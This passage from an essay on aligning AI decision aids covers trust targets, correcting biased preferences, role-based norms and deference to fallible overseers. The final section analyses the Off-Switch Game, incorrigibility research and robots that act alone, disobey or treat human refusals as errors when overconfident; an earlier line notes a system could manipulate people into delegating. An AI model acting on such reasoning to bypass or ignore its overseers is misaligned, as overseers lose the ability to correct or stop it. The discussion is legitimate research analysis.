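Kitware gives the target for this phase in two ways. One is to raise people's preference for matched systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. The other, in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), is to raise the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. These are different goals, because someone could prefer the matched system every time and still want to make most decisions personally. The second would also reward a system for persuading people to hand over decisions they ought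 to keep. Cyber defence could provide a better test of trust, because defenders can often find out later whether an attack succeeded. Researchers could check whether the systems people trust most also stop the most attacks.

### What people would choose without their biases

A medic who fixates on the word "asthma" would presumably want a system to ignore it. This suggests that the standard could be what people would choose if nothing distorted their judgement. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used this kind of standard in their 2008 book *Nudge*, calling a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control.

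In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to apply this idea to medical decisions. Doctors can estimate how bad an illness is for a patient by asking for the highest risk of death the patient would accept in return for a cure. Suppose the answer is 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of full health. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, and the patient follows expected utility theory, living with the illness is worth 0.9. But on a standard estimate from prospect theory, people making choices treat a 90% chance as if it were only about 71%. If this patient does the same, living with the illness is worth about 0.71. This calculation ignores loss aversion, which the researchers also correct for.

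That correction changes the advice. With a value of 0.71, expected utility theory recommends the operation at any risk of death up to 29%, but the patient has said that 10% is the limit. A system that relies on the correction could therefore recommend an operation with a 25% risk of death, on the grounds that the patient would accept it if they weighed probabilities properly.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this whole approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, where errors in the shell make the person's behaviour depart from the agent's true preferences, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

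In one of their examples, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose a customer takes cake when it is in front and fruit when that is in front. Neither choice has to be a mistake, because the customer may know all about both foods, reason perfectly well and feel more like eating cake when it is in front of them. People can use good reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but it doesn't have to give them a fixed preference between cake and fruit, so the customer's choice might still depend on the display even if we removed every error.

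The same could be true of triage. A medic might favour the bystander when the description begins with the crime, and the thief when it begins with the injuries. If the medic still has both reactions after careful thought, there is no single answer for a system to learn.

Critics could also call the approach paternalistic, because someone has to decide that the patient's limit of 10% reflects a distorted sense of probability and not a reasonable dread of dying on the operating table. This is a normative assumption that can't be inferred from the patient's answers.

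The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues in 2016 that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent, by treating a correction as a way of getting better evidence about what would benefit someone. This seems right for the asthma chart. We don't need a theory of the medic's true self to know that the medic was trying to treat the illness the patient actually had. Hausman's approach is less helpful for the patient with the 10% limit, because the dispute there is about what would benefit them.

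Another reply is to let people decide which of their own choices are mistakes. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tried this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had picked, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants changed their choices to fit the rule, but not in every case. These changes are stronger evidence of a mistake than a researcher's opinion, because the participants chose the rule themselves. However, some participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

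Asking people directly removes much of the paternalism. A doctor could explain the calculation to the patient and then accept whatever limit the patient gives. But the answer may depend on how the doctor explains it, and asking works only when the person is available and has time to think. A medic can't ask an unconscious casualty, and a medic with fifty casualties has no time to reflect on each choice.

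A survey in *Position* (2026) asks people to consider AI systems for life-or-death decisions, such as allocating kidneys when a hospital is short of staff. Some of the systems follow idealised preferences, meaning they reason as the respondent would want to reason with enough time and information. The survey separately varies whether the respondent can modify the system's reasoning. This distinction is useful because a developer may guess wrongly what someone would want on reflection, and the person can correct the mistake only if the system allows changes.

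### Duties that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, rather than match the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. Everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on the norms. The paper's reasons are that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. We usually judge doctors by a similar standard. We expect them to tell the truth about a diagnosis, keep it confidential and treat patients they dislike, whether or not they share our preferences.

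A system that follows a military doctor's duties avoids favouring the home unit, because it treats the worse-injured enemy first, however high the medic's affiliation focus. People can also accept these duties without sharing values. Two people who disagree about whether thieves deserve less care can both accept a rule that doctors decide by medical need, because either might one day be the patient.

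Deciding who gets to agree is the hard part. Enemy casualties, for example, have no say in an army's triage manual. The Geneva Convention partly solves this, because governments accepted it without knowing whose soldiers would later need care from the other side. No equivalent agreement covers AI assistants. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules for their own models, and although they may consult other people, consultation is far from an agreement among everyone affected.

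Even a careful process can produce a bad norm. In the United States, a national network sets the rules for allocating kidneys. It seeks public comment, and its board includes doctors, patients and donor families. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, roughly a fifth of normal. For years, many hospitals used formulas that raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% in one common version. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given almost 21, and so started building up waiting time later. The network banned these formulas in 2022 and then required hospitals to correct the waiting times of affected patients.

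An AI system that followed accepted practice before 2022 would have delayed those patients too. But the case also shows that people can see public norms, object to them and get them changed. The same bias would be much harder to challenge if it were hidden in a system's model of one expert, or in a developer's estimate of what patients would want on reflection.

Norms can also conflict. A military medic has duties as a doctor and as a soldier, and commanders have sometimes wanted the lightly wounded treated first so that they could return to the fight. The Geneva Convention settles that conflict, but not conflicts between two medical duties. A medic may save more lives by leaving a patient to look for other casualties, but also has a duty to the patient who already depends on them. The search-or-stay attribute measures this choice, and good doctors disagree about it.

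A role can therefore rule out some choices without determining which of the rest to make. Copying a responsible expert is much easier to defend when the choice falls within these limits. For example, the surgeon in charge of a hospital may reasonably decide how far medics should search for more casualties, but has no authority to make enemy soldiers wait for treatment.

### Deferring to a fallible person

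A system that is unsure what people want could ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, 2017) models a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, proposing is never worse than acting directly or switching itself off, because it keeps the benefit of the good actions and avoids the harm of the bad ones.

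Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. If it acts alone, it gets on average

0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2

Now suppose it asks an overseer who is right with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. The overseer allows a good action with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*, so the average is

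0.6 · *p* · 10 − 0.4 · (1 − *p*) · 10 = 10*p* − 4

| Chance that the overseer is right (*p*) | Average if the robot asks | Average if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

Asking is better only if *p* is above 0.6, which is also the robot's own chance of being right if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should defer to anyone more reliable than its own best guess. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should therefore ask only an overseer who is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot generally has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain or as the person becomes less rational.

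The calculation assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose the robot believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, when the true figure is still 0.6, and the overseer is right 90% of the time. By the robot's figures, acting alone is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting alone is worth 2 and asking is worth 5. The robot's overconfidence makes oversight more necessary but also leads it to ignore a good overseer. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives related examples in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of what people value remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

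The robot's estimate of *p* may also be wrong. If it estimates that this overseer is right only half the time, it will act alone and lose the same 3 points on average. An overconfident robot that is sure its proposals are good may also treat every refusal as the overseer's mistake, so the more often a person stops it, the less it expects to gain from asking.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when a person gives imperfect orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences from many orders can serve the person better than one that obeys each order. But if the robot's model of those preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can disobey when it should have obeyed.

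A single figure for how often an overseer is right can also hide how much harm the overseer's mistakes do. Suppose an action is worth +10 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the other 1%. An overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, but the average value is −0.1, the same as with no overseer. An overseer who allows 90% of the good actions and stops 90% of the bad ones is right less often, but raises the average to about 7.9. However, people who see 99 good actions for every bad one tend to stop checking, as with the drivers who rarely had to take over.

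Asking also takes time. In the original example, if the delay lowers the score by 1 point, asking is worthwhile only if the overseer is right more than 70% of the time. If it lowers the score by 4 points or more, asking is never better than acting alone, even with a perfect overseer. This is a serious problem in triage, where a patient can bleed to death while a system waits for an answer. DARPA's call excluded systems that need a person to make the difficult decisions. But in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expects the research to support both fully automated decisions and ones that people can override.

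The calculation also assumes that the overseer can be right or wrong, but in the case of the thief and the bystander, whether the overseer is right depends on the standard. Suppose a medic oversees 100 triage decisions. The medic might be right in 95 of them by the Geneva Convention, and in 80 by what the medic would think after a week's reflection. If the standard is the medic's own way of deciding, the medic is right in all 100, apart from slips. A robot can't estimate *p* until someone has chosen between these standards, so deference can't replace a standard. It does let a person stop a system that is applying the wrong standard.
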